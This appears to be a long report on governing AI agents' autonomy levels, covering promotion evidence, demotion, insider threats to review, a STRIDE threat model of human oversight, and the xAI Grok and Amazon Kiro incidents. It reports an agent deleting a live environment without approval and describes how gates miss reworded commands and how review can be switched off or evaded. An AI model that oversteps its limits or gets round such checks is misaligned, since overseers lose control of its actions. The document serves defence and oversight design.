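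Suppose the payments agent needs 149 clean runs to be promoted, it gets 2% of its corrections wrong, and each rejection resets the count. Let q be the chance that the reviewer does not reject a given correction. If the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong corrections and never rejects a right one, they reject 1.6% of all corrections, so q is 0.984.

To reach a streak of N, the agent must first reach a streak of N − 1 and then get through one more review. If it fails that review, it starts again from zero. So the expected number of reviews for a streak of N is the expected number for N − 1, plus one, all divided by q. Repeating that step from the beginning gives the formula that Taneja and Weber use:

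(1 − q^N) / ((1 − q) × q^N)

They call the result the expected number of approvals, though it includes the reviews that end in rejection.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | q | Expected reviews before promotion | Average number of wrong corrections in the final 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.980 | 965 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.984 | 629 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.996 | 204 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 1 | 149 | 3.0 |

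The agent is the same in every row, but it gets promoted sooner under a worse reviewer. If the reviewer approves everything without looking, the agent has a perfect record in less than a third of a day, and the company then promotes it even though it makes ten wrong corrections a day.

A stricter tolerance makes the difference much larger, but it still does little to hold back an agent whose reviewer misses most errors. Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of only 0.5% for changes to account numbers, which requires 598 clean runs, and the agent makes 25 such changes a day. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the agent would need more than a century on average to pass. With one who catches 20%, it would pass in about 100 days, and with one who catches nothing, in 24 days.

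Reviewers seem to become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more. The increase was 9.1 points for reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for reviewers of Devin, another coding agent. Better agents could explain some of this, but the study's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments points more towards habit. Less careful reviewers would also make fewer corrections, which *The Digital Apprentice* treats as a sign that the agent has improved. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

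Planted errors also help estimate the agent's own failure rate more accurately. If reviewers reject 8 of 500 corrections and catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the agent probably made about 10 mistakes, since 8 divided by 0.8 is 10. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A postcode from the wrong country would be too obvious, so a fair test would use something like a swapped digit in an account number.

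A direct audit would be better. The company could draw 149 of the agent's proposals at random before the operator sees them, and have someone else check each against the supplier's letter without knowing what the operator decided. If all 149 are right, the formula supports a claim about the agent itself. This audit doesn't rely on the approval record, and Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to solve the selection problem from that record alone. It requires 149 careful checks, less than a third of one day's normal reviews, so the company has little excuse to skip it. No one person should run the agent, choose the sample and check it, because an insider who wants a promotion could then falsify the result.

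### Actions that should stay under review

Some actions should need approval however good the agent's record is. Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 classes by severity, and their software blocks promotion for the 13 most severe. These include deleting a code repository, changing passwords or access rights, releasing software to live systems and running code fetched from the internet. They reason that a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible. Jarmak proposes a similar permanent floor for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. By default, Bara keeps human review for all high-consequence work, even when the agent has long performed well at the task.

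A second reason is that some failures are so rare that, as Jarmak says, a deployment may never gather enough observations to justify promotion, even if every result so far has been good. Suppose the payments company could accept one wrong account number in 10,000 changes. The formula would then require 29,956 clean runs, which would take almost 1,200 days at 25 changes a day. The company would almost certainly have changed the model or the database by then.

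An agent that got one account-number change in 10,000 wrong would do far better without review than people do with it. If people make errors in 2% of changes and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, one change in 250 is still wrong after review. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban on unreviewed changes, but the company can't show from its own records that its agent is that accurate. Review also protects against an employee who deliberately feeds the agent a false account number, a risk that an error rate doesn't measure.

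A ban also works only if software recognises the banned action. In a test by Taneja and Weber, an agent tried to install 53 add-ons whose instructions included an action from the banned classes. It attempted such an action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped all 23. The gate did much worse when Taneja and Weber reworded dangerous commands. It recognised an average of 52% across eight ways of rewording them, and it missed all three cases that downloaded a program in one command and ran it in another. A gate for the payments agent would make an equivalent mistake if it judged a change by its label. An "address update" that replaces the whole supplier record could also replace the account number, so the gate should check which fields have changed.

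The company can sometimes move an action out of the banned group by making it reversible. For example, if the company holds payments to new account numbers for three days, a lower standard of evidence may be enough. The lower standard should end if anyone removes the hold.

### Automatic demotion

Lowering a level should take less evidence than raising it, because a needless demotion wastes staff time, while a needless promotion can send money to the wrong account. Bara lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. Weber and Taneja likewise require no authorisation for a move towards less autonomy. The software therefore has to let staff lower the level without letting them raise it.

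Software can also demote an agent automatically. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a skill loses its level when the correction rate passes a limit or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that an occasional mistake does not move the level up and down. Bara's rules demote an agent immediately after a critical error or after two consecutive cycles with an error rate above the threshold. With two-week cycles, an agent that makes too many smaller errors could keep its level for four weeks. That seems too long for an agent that changes 500 records a day.

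These triggers need data, and promotion removes the main source of it, the review of each correction. Without that review, the correction rate no longer measures anything, so the company has to keep checking a sample. For agents whose work people check only afterwards, Bara suggests starting with 20%. If the payments company promotes its 475 daily name and address corrections, that means 95 checks a day. At a 2% error rate, checkers who catch 80% of errors would find one or two a day. If the error rate rose to 6%, they would find four or five. The company might need a few days to rule out bad luck, and the agent would make about 28 wrong corrections on each of those days. Supplier complaints and returned payments should also count, since they may reveal errors that the sample missed.

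A demotion also has to apply to work already under way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that places an order to buy or sell shares. The system authorises the order, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit while the order waits in a queue. A program that treats the order as already approved would still carry it out. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any action that carries an old number. Tests with a simulated broker showed that this can work, though only in that setting. If the payments company demotes its agent at noon, the corrections still in the queue should go to a reviewer.

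### Expiry dates and re-testing

Evidence for a promotion can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is still valid from evidence that still applies. A test report from March may be genuine and accurate, but it no longer applies if the company switched models in April. A change outside the agent can have the same effect. In Shajari's example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets should lose some authority when markets become turbulent.

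An expiry date is the simplest protection against evidence going out of date unnoticed. The company could grant each promotion for 90 days, after which the agent returns to "act after approval" unless somebody renews the promotion on fresh evidence. An expiry date also helps when someone wants to loosen a level briefly. The agent owner who turned off review on a Friday, planning to turn it back on after the weekend, would not have had to remember to do so. Certain events, such as a change to the model, should end a promotion before the 90 days are up.

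A new model is the clearest reason to reconsider an agent's level. Jarmak says a record describes one model version with one set of prompts and surrounding software, and changing any of them reopens the question. *Making Agents More Consistent* counts moving a skill's reference version to a new model as a demotion, because the earlier comparisons no longer hold. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to shadow mode if the information it receives changes or if it starts taking more unsupported actions, and keep it there until it passes new replays and small live trials.

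If every update required another ten weeks of full review, a company whose vendor updates its model every two months would never benefit from a promotion. It might also delay useful updates, including security fixes. Khan and K S suggest replaying the same tasks on the old and new versions and automatically demoting the agent if the results get worse. The payments company could keep 1,000 old requests for which it knows the right answer, including every one the agent got wrong. The new model could work through them overnight without touching a live record.

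Passing the replay should shorten the new trial, not replace it. Old requests can't include a type of fraud that first appears next month, and a new model may fail on cases that the old one handled easily. The company also has to know when the model has changed. Some vendors let customers stay on one version. If the vendor doesn't, the software should check the version before each batch and lower the level if the version has changed.

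### Whether easy demotion floods reviewers

The main objection to easy demotion is that it gives human reviewers more work. If the payments company demotes name and address corrections, its reviewers go from 25 checks a day to 500. Some of them may have moved to other jobs after the company promoted that task, and those who remain will have to hurry.

Research on tired reviewers supports this worry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety is highest when an agent refers only some of its actions to a person, because each extra request makes the reviewer more likely to approve without thinking. Worse review also increases the amount of review an agent needs. *READY or Not* (2026), on the reliability of agents in companies, tested 496 policies for deciding which cases go to a person. When the assumed success rate of reviewers fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing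 review rose by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. At the 80% rate, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person. Overloading reviewers could therefore make them less reliable, which would justify sending them even more cases.

At the payments company, most of the harm would come from account-number changes. Reviewers used to check these 25 changes separately, but would now have to find them among 500 corrections. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 40% as a result, a wrong account number would get through about every three days instead of every ten. Demoting a low-risk class would therefore weaken the company's control over the most dangerous one. An insider could do this on purpose to hide a false account number in a crowded queue.

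Under Bara's framework, a team that lacks the capacity to check the work it has planned should change the plan and keep the checks. Without this rule, demotion could make a shortage of reviewers worse, because the shortage is itself a reason for demotion and a lower level needs more checking. For the payments company, the rule means accepting fewer corrections. If its reviewers can check 200 a day with care, they should take the 25 account numbers first, then 175 names and addresses, and let the other 300 wait.

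That protects the account numbers, but by Friday 1,500 corrections would be waiting, the same backlog that led the agent owner to turn off review in the earlier example. Slowing the work is a solution only if managers have agreed in advance that suppliers may have to wait, or have arranged for extra staff.

The company can also make demotions narrower. Weber and Taneja's software for repeat tasks can withdraw autonomy for some kinds of input and keep it for the rest. If the agent has started to misread Portuguese addresses, only those need to go back to reviewers. A demotion ordered by one person could cover one action class for one day, long enough for the agent owner to investigate. A serious error could still stop the agent completely.

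If an investigation finds that a demotion was a false alarm, and that the agent made no error and nothing about it has changed, the approvers should be able to restore the old level the same day on the original evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a demoted skill to meet all the promotion conditions again, with new authorisation. That is sensible if the agent has become worse, but if one mistaken report gives a team ten weeks of extra review, people will hesitate before making another.

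## How an insider can remove review, and how much harm follows

The rules on evidence and demotion help only if people follow them. At the payments company, an insider could end review of the agent's corrections without asking the approvers, or by showing them misleading evidence. Review can end in five main ways.

| How review ends | Insiders it fits | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the setting directly | Malicious, careless or under pressure | A changed value, perhaps with a name and a time |
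| The agent runs under an account with too much access | Mostly careless, though a malicious colleague can exploit it | An old grant of access, while the level stays the same |
| Someone rewrites the rules that define a level and keeps its name | Malicious or under pressure | A difference between two versions of the rules |
| Someone falsifies or selects the evidence for a promotion | Malicious or under pressure | A proper-looking approval that does not match the original records |
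| Nobody closes an emergency exception | Under pressure at first, then careless | A recorded start with no recorded end |

Raising the setting directly takes only one change, which a fraudster, an engineer who copies the wrong file or an agent owner with a backlog could make. The change may also be small, such as leaving the payments agent at "act after approval" and exempting only its account-number changes. Checking people's access when they join is not enough. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI security can learn from personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) observe that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them.

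Excess access can let an agent act without review even though its autonomy level stays the same. An engineer might give the payments agent's account full rights to the supplier table to fix a fault, then forget to revoke them. The grant may cause harm years later, when a search for recent changes would miss it.

Leftover access of this kind is hard to clear up. Montrieux and colleagues point out that administrators struggle to keep accurate track of who can access what in a running system. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, found that half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud systems run by outside suppliers remained unfixed after almost eight months. Verizon says cloud permissions are so finely divided that people with normal deadlines can hardly judge which ones are excessive.

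Rewriting an autonomy level's rules is less obvious than changing the level, because the name stays the same. "Act after approval" might require an operator to agree to each correction. A manager who wants a shorter queue could change the rule so that a correction counts as approved if nobody objects within ten minutes. Every report would still show "act after approval". Someone under pressure could call this a clarification, and a fraudster might choose it because it attracts little attention. An auditor who checked only who can change the level would not notice.

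The company can find such a change only if it keeps old versions of its rules and compares them. The rules need as much protection as the setting, especially for agents with a lot of freedom. Zheng and colleagues say that when an agent works at the scale of a whole system, failures come more often from errors in design or specification than in execution.

A promotion based on falsified evidence looks entirely proper. The approvers see a good record and agree, and the log correctly records their approval. Fraudsters often falsify documents to hide what they did. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that 28% involved false electronic documents and 28% involved altered ones. Only 11% involved no attempt at concealment.

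An insider can also mislead the approvers without forging anything. With its 2% error rate, the payments agent has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in a batch of 149 corrections. If the agent owner has 20 batches checked and shows the approvers only the best, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 64%. The agent makes enough corrections to fill 20 batches in six days. An owner under pressure might do this without feeling dishonest, by deciding that the bad batches came from unusual days. The rejected batches would reveal the problem if someone other than the owner kept them.

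Emergency access lets staff skip normal approval in a crisis, with a time limit and a later review. The payments company might let its agent run unattended for one day because most of the reviewers are ill. If nobody ends the exception, the agent has been permanently promoted without anyone having looked at the evidence. A malicious insider then only has to notice that review is still off. The log shows when the exception began, but people rarely check whether the entry ending it is missing.

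An agent that can edit its own limits could make some of these changes without any insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers report whether their models can increase their own access.

### Human oversight as a target

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone could attack the people who oversee an AI system and the software they use. Most research on human oversight examines whether people can spot the system's mistakes. Ditz and Lazar, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and their co-authors treat oversight as if it were a computer application and apply threat modelling, a standard way to look for weak points before an attacker finds them.

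The analysis begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom among the AI system, its users, the oversight staff, the software those staff use, their superiors and an outside advisory board. The AI system sends operating data to the oversight staff, who can send back corrections or a shutdown command. The staff also send reports to their superiors and receive instructions from them.

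Ditz and colleagues then mark each boundary where one party has more privileges than another. In security, a privilege is usually a right to take an action such as writing data or running software. They extend the term to include the right to intervene, so oversight staff rank above the AI system and below their own superiors.

The next step is to look for six types of threat, known by their initials as STRIDE. Microsoft engineers devised the list in 1999 for ordinary software, but it also applies to the payments company.

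| Threat type | Meaning | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under a false identity | An outsider logs in as an approver |
| Tampering | Changing data or a system maliciously | Someone rewrites the rules for "act after approval" |
| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden that others cannot trace | An administrator raises the level and deletes the record |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | An operator finds out which errors the company planted to test reviewers |
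| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Someone floods the review queue with trivial corrections |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond one's own | An operator obtains an approver's role |

Ditz and colleagues also list what an attacker could damage. Besides passwords and user data, the list includes four conditions for effective oversight, which come from earlier research:

- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the AI system and understands what an intervention would do.
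- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the AI system does.
- **Self-control:** the overseer is in charge of their own actions, which fatigue or a threat can prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly.

A wrongful promotion takes causal power from the payments operator. The operator may understand the agent perfectly, be alert and mean well, but can't stop a wrong correction before it takes effect. At "act and report", the operator keeps some power, because a person who reads the report can still reverse a change. At "unattended", a change can be reversed only if somebody notices a problem.

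The insider may have damaged another condition of effective oversight before the agent was promoted to a higher autonomy level. False evidence deprives the approvers of epistemic access, a threat takes away their self-control, and a bribe changes their intentions. Lowering the agent's level again restores only the operator's causal power, so an approver who took a bribe to allow the promotion can still approve the next one.

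Ditz and colleagues identify three ways into the oversight system: the users' login, the oversight staff's login and the access that comes with a superior's authority. Only superiors have enough privileges to use all three. Yet the threat that the study lists for superiors is spoofing, in which somebody uses a false identity. The study does not examine the case of a real manager telling the agent owner to switch off review, although that seems more likely at the payments company than an impostor.

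The omission is serious because senior people do the most damage when they commit fraud. In ACFE's cases, owners and executives committed 16% of frauds, with a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their frauds also went undetected for longer, a median of 23 months instead of eight. Part of the difference must come from the larger sums executives handle, but an executive can also tell the people who would normally object to leave something alone.

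The study lists bribery and coercion under repudiation. Someone can bribe or threaten an overseer into carrying out a forbidden action, and an overseer with access to the logs can then hide it. Ditz and colleagues recommend training in recognising improper influence, conflict-of-interest rules and secure whistleblowing channels. These would probably help an approver who has been threatened and wants a way out, but they would do much less about one who has accepted money. The study is theoretical, so it doesn't test these measures or estimate how often any of the attacks happen.

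There is a little evidence on how many employees an outsider could blackmail. Verizon cites research by the security company NetClean, covering almost 270,000 work computers, in which about 1 in 500 employees had opened highly compromising material. The research did not count actual blackmail, so this figure measures only vulnerability. Still, Martin and Mercer consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, to have the greatest potential for harm. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading AI developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against such insiders.

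### How much harm a wrongful promotion does

When nobody means any harm, the damage from a wrongful promotion depends mainly on how long the promotion lasts. If someone wrongly promotes the payments agent to unattended, all ten of its daily mistakes take effect, instead of the two that reviewers miss.

| Time until somebody restores review | Wrong corrections with review | Wrong corrections without review |
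|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| One day | 2 | 10 |
| Seven days | 14 | 70 |
| 67 days | 134 | 670 |

The one-hour figures assume that the agent works around the clock. If it did all its work in an eight-hour day, an hour without review would let through 1.25 wrong corrections. The last row uses the average time organisations took to contain an insider incident, according to Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Organisations contained only 13% of incidents in less than 30 days.

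The number of extra wrong corrections is:

corrections per day × error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch × days without review

Without review, the payments agent makes 500 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 8 extra wrong corrections a day. Finding the promotion within an hour instead of a week therefore prevents almost all of the harm.

By the same formula, a company with poor reviewers loses less when review stops. If the reviewers caught only 20% of errors, eight wrong corrections a day would already be getting through, and switching off review would add two more. A company with tired reviewers could switch off review, see little change in the number of complaints and conclude that the agent was safe, when complaints had barely changed because the reviewers were already missing most errors.

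This arithmetic doesn't apply to a malicious insider. It counts mistakes that happen at random, most of them in records where a mistake does limited damage. A fraudster needs only one false correction, and can choose the supplier, the new account number and the day, perhaps just before the company pays a large invoice.

The payments agent makes a correction about every three minutes, so an insider would need to switch off review for only a few minutes. The company could lose the full amount of the invoice, even though the formula predicts only about 0.03 extra wrong corrections in five minutes. Discovering the promotion within the hour worked well for accidental errors, but with fraud it may be too late to prevent the loss and only help the company learn how it happened.

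A more accurate agent would not help either. Even a payments agent that never made a mistake could enter the fraudster's account number, because it would be correctly carrying out a false request. Yet for that agent, the formula would put the harm from losing review at zero.

The reviewers' 80% catch rate is misleading here because it measures how well they spot the agent's mistakes, and a fraudster would prepare a change that looked right. If the fraudster is also the operator who reviews the changes, the chance of catching the fraud falls to nearly zero, whether or not the agent is promoted.

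Many frauds continue for months, so quick detection still limits the total loss. In ACFE's study, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $100,000 for those detected in seven to 12 months. Check and payment tampering, the category that includes changing who receives a payment, had a median loss of $114,000 over 13 months. But to prevent the first theft, the company has to stop the promotion or hold the payment long enough for someone to check it.

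### How common insider incidents are

The main studies of insider incidents give a rough idea of how often insiders cause trouble and how much of it is deliberate, but they do not measure how often employees wrongly raise an AI agent's autonomy level.

The longest series of figures on insider incidents comes from surveys by CERT, a cybersecurity division at Carnegie Mellon University, and partners that included the US Secret Service. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) reports that in surveys from 2004 to 2018, between 34% and 55% of organisations had experienced an insider incident. These figures are old, and organisations that answer a cybercrime survey may not be typical.

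CERT also collects individual cases, but they are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2017) bases its statistics only on US incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and excludes dismissed or settled cases. If a company quietly fired a dishonest operator, the statistics would not include the incident.

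Verizon examined over 22,000 breaches for its 2026 report and found that insiders played a part in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier. Errors accounted for nearly 9% of breaches and deliberate misuse of access for just under 4%.

Convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches caused by deliberate misuse, money in 33% and a grudge in 4%. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. An agent owner who switches off review to clear a backlog is similar, because both know the rule and break it to get their work done. If these motives are typical, employees who misused their access for money caused only about 1% of all breaches.

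That 1% probably understates how common fraud is. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone has disclosed data to an unauthorised party. An insider could use the payments agent to redirect an invoice without any data leaving the company, and that theft would not count as a breach.

Ponemon Institute uses a broader definition, which includes any damage to a company's core data, networks or systems. It studied 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations and attributed 53% to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to outsiders with stolen credentials. Every organisation had already had at least one serious incident, so the figures can't show how common such incidents are elsewhere. The sponsor, DTEX, sells products for managing insider risk.

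Verizon and the Ponemon Institute measure different things, but both find about twice as many mistakes as deliberate acts. The payments company should therefore expect most wrongful promotions to come from people who mean no harm. It still can't ignore the malicious ones, because one could cost more than months of ordinary errors.

ACFE doesn't estimate frequency either, because its cases come from fraud investigators, but it does show which weaknesses made fraud possible. The main weakness was a lack of internal controls in a third of cases, someone overriding an existing control in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. A company that sets up action review but lets an insider switch it off has fixed the lack of controls but can still have them overridden.

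Better hiring would not remove the risk. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders began to do harm only after joining. Of the organisations in ACFE's study, 64% had run a background check on the fraudster before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying.

An outsider who steals an approver's login poses the same threat as a dishonest approver because, as Ditz and colleagues point out, the system attributes everything the outsider does to the real account holder. The payments company's log would show a familiar name making a permitted change. Vetting and the fear of dismissal have no effect on an outsider, so the company has to limit what each account can do by itself.

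## What happened at xAI and Amazon

The best-documented cases of people bypassing a check on an AI system come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Amazon. At xAI, somebody changed a chatbot's instructions without approval in February 2025 and again in May. At Amazon, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live system in December 2025 without a second person's approval. Only the Amazon case involves an agent's freedom to act, but the xAI changes, which affected what a chatbot wrote, show how one employee can alter an AI system that serves the public.

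### xAI, February 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, also answers posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt, which applies to every conversation. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

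xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone at the company to confirm it. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". So an employee who was apparently still new could change the live prompt alone. Either xAI had no rule that a second person must agree, or its software did not enforce the rule.

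Users noticed the change because xAI let them read the prompt. Several people on X pointed out the new line, and Babuschkin said that xAI then removed it immediately. "The system is working as it should," he wrote. This seems too generous, because outsiders caught the change only after it had taken effect. It also helped that the line was in plain English. A supplier who saw one altered value in the payments agent's settings file would not know what it meant.

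Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved. xAI is the only source for who made the change and why, and the change protected the company's owner from criticism, so some scepticism is reasonable. If the account is true, the employee was careless rather than malicious.

### xAI, May 2025

By May, xAI had a code review process in which a second person was supposed to check prompt changes before they went live. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone bypassed this process and edited Grok's prompt. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

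Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player had earned. CNBC got similar replies when it tried.

This time, people noticed the replies rather than the prompt. The replies were easy to notice because they were so out of place. If the edit had affected only questions about South African politics, it might have lasted much longer.

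xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, and made three promises. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

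xAI did not explain how the person avoided review. They may have been able to write to the live prompt directly, or a colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, and those faults need different repairs. xAI also didn't name the person or give a motive. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible. Grok produced a reply blaming "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

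Neither xAI incident raised Grok's autonomy level. Grok was already posting replies on X without a person approving each one, and the edits to its prompt changed only what it wrote. But some companies also keep an agent's limits in its prompt, and someone with the access the xAI employee had in February could delete them.

The May case also shows how important it is to review changes to an agent that runs unattended. Nobody was checking Grok's individual replies, so reviewing the prompt was the last chance for a person to stop the new instruction before the public saw its effects.

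### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish prompts, but the published text did not always match what Grok was using. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed the public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments. Anyone could have read that instruction beforehand, but readers had no power to block it.

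xAI blamed a separate change. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to Grok's software brought back a set of obsolete instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI described it as a faulty update, not as an employee evading review, and said it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

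One sentence in the instructions that xAI blamed told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Simon Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. He concluded that updating the GitHub page by hand was inadequate and that xAI should have it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Willison (2025) also noted that xAI did publish a later prompt change that July.

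So xAI only partly kept its promise to publish its prompts. The promise of round-the-clock monitoring also looks weak, since 16 hours is a long time for offensive public posts to continue. Outsiders can't verify the promise about review, because it depends on who has access to what inside the company, and a published prompt doesn't show whether a second person agreed to it.

### Amazon, December 2025

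In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about the incident, according to GeekWire. The Decoder, also citing the newspaper, reports that Amazon posted an internal review of the outage.

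Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Financial Times report. But the engineer involved had broader permissions than lower-ranking staff. Because Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the person running it, the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and could make the change without approval.

The public learned of the outage only in February 2026, when the newspaper reported it. Amazon responded the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon said the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any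 developer tool, or with no tool.

This is a strong defence, because an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand or with a simple script. No published account describes Kiro bypassing a technical limit. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. If Amazon had banned Kiro but left the role's permissions unchanged, another mistake could have caused the same outage.

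Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The employee and Amazon agree that the damage was limited, but disagree on whether the main fault was the engineer's permissions or the decision to let the agent work alone.

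The employee spoke of outages in the plural because several Amazon staff had described a second incident. TechTarget reported that the newspaper's sources linked the two outages to Kiro and Amazon Q, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was not denying that it occurred.

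### Two descriptions of the same failure

When an agent works through an engineer's account, that account's permissions can determine whether anyone has to check the agent's actions. AWS, however, called the December outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

If Gizmodo's summary is right, the agent needed no approvals under this engineer but would have needed two under a more junior one, even with the same model. Whoever gave the engineer the broader role probably didn't realise they were also giving more autonomy to any agent the engineer ran.

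A fix based on either description would have worked. A narrower role for the engineer would have blocked the deletion. Requiring approval for Kiro's deletions, whoever runs it, would have made somebody look at the plan first. If Amazon corrects only this engineer's role, the same thing could happen with the next role that is too broad.

Amazon is right that a person could have caused the outage by hand, but a person would have been less likely to, because an engineer about to delete a live environment would usually hesitate, if only from fear of the consequences. A role with too much access may do no harm for years because the people who hold it are careful, but an agent with the same access can cause an outage the first time it picks a bad solution. Amazon has said it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it provided no data that outsiders could analyse,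 according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, which excerpts a report in The Register.

It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for the engineer's approval before the deletion. Kiro asks for approval by default, so one person approved the deletion unless somebody had turned that setting off, in which case possibly nobody did. The senior employee's remark about letting the agent work without intervention suggests that it was off. Amazon's statement does not settle this, so we don't know whether the engineer made a poor decision about one action or had given up action review altogether.

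Management may have added to the pressure to use Kiro freely. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Nobody has shown that this goal contributed to the outage. But in October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers, introduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that called measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed". The memo warned that using them as targets could lead to bad outcomes such as higher costs and needless complexity. Skipped review would be another plausible result, since an engineer who has to use an agent every week and still meet deadlines has a reason to stop checking its work.

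Developers outside Amazon also sometimes use AI-written code without checking it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to their projects.

### Amazon's later rules

After the December outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which means a colleague has to review access to live systems. That addresses the lack of a second reviewer, but The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If an engineer needs a colleague's agreement only once to get access, and an agent then uses that access all day, nobody reviews the agent's individual actions.

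Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a single week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices (Financial Times, recounted in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Internal documents attributed the outage on 5 March to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. The documents put the loss at 6.3 million orders. As in December, someone had skipped approval, but there is no good evidence that an AI agent made this change.

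An earlier outage, on 2 March, led to about 120,000 lost orders, and the documents listed Amazon Q as one of its causes. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, presumably this one. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

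That failure happened at the equivalent of suggest-only, where a person was involved but did not stop the mistake. Keeping an agent at suggest-only helps only if people check its suggestions.

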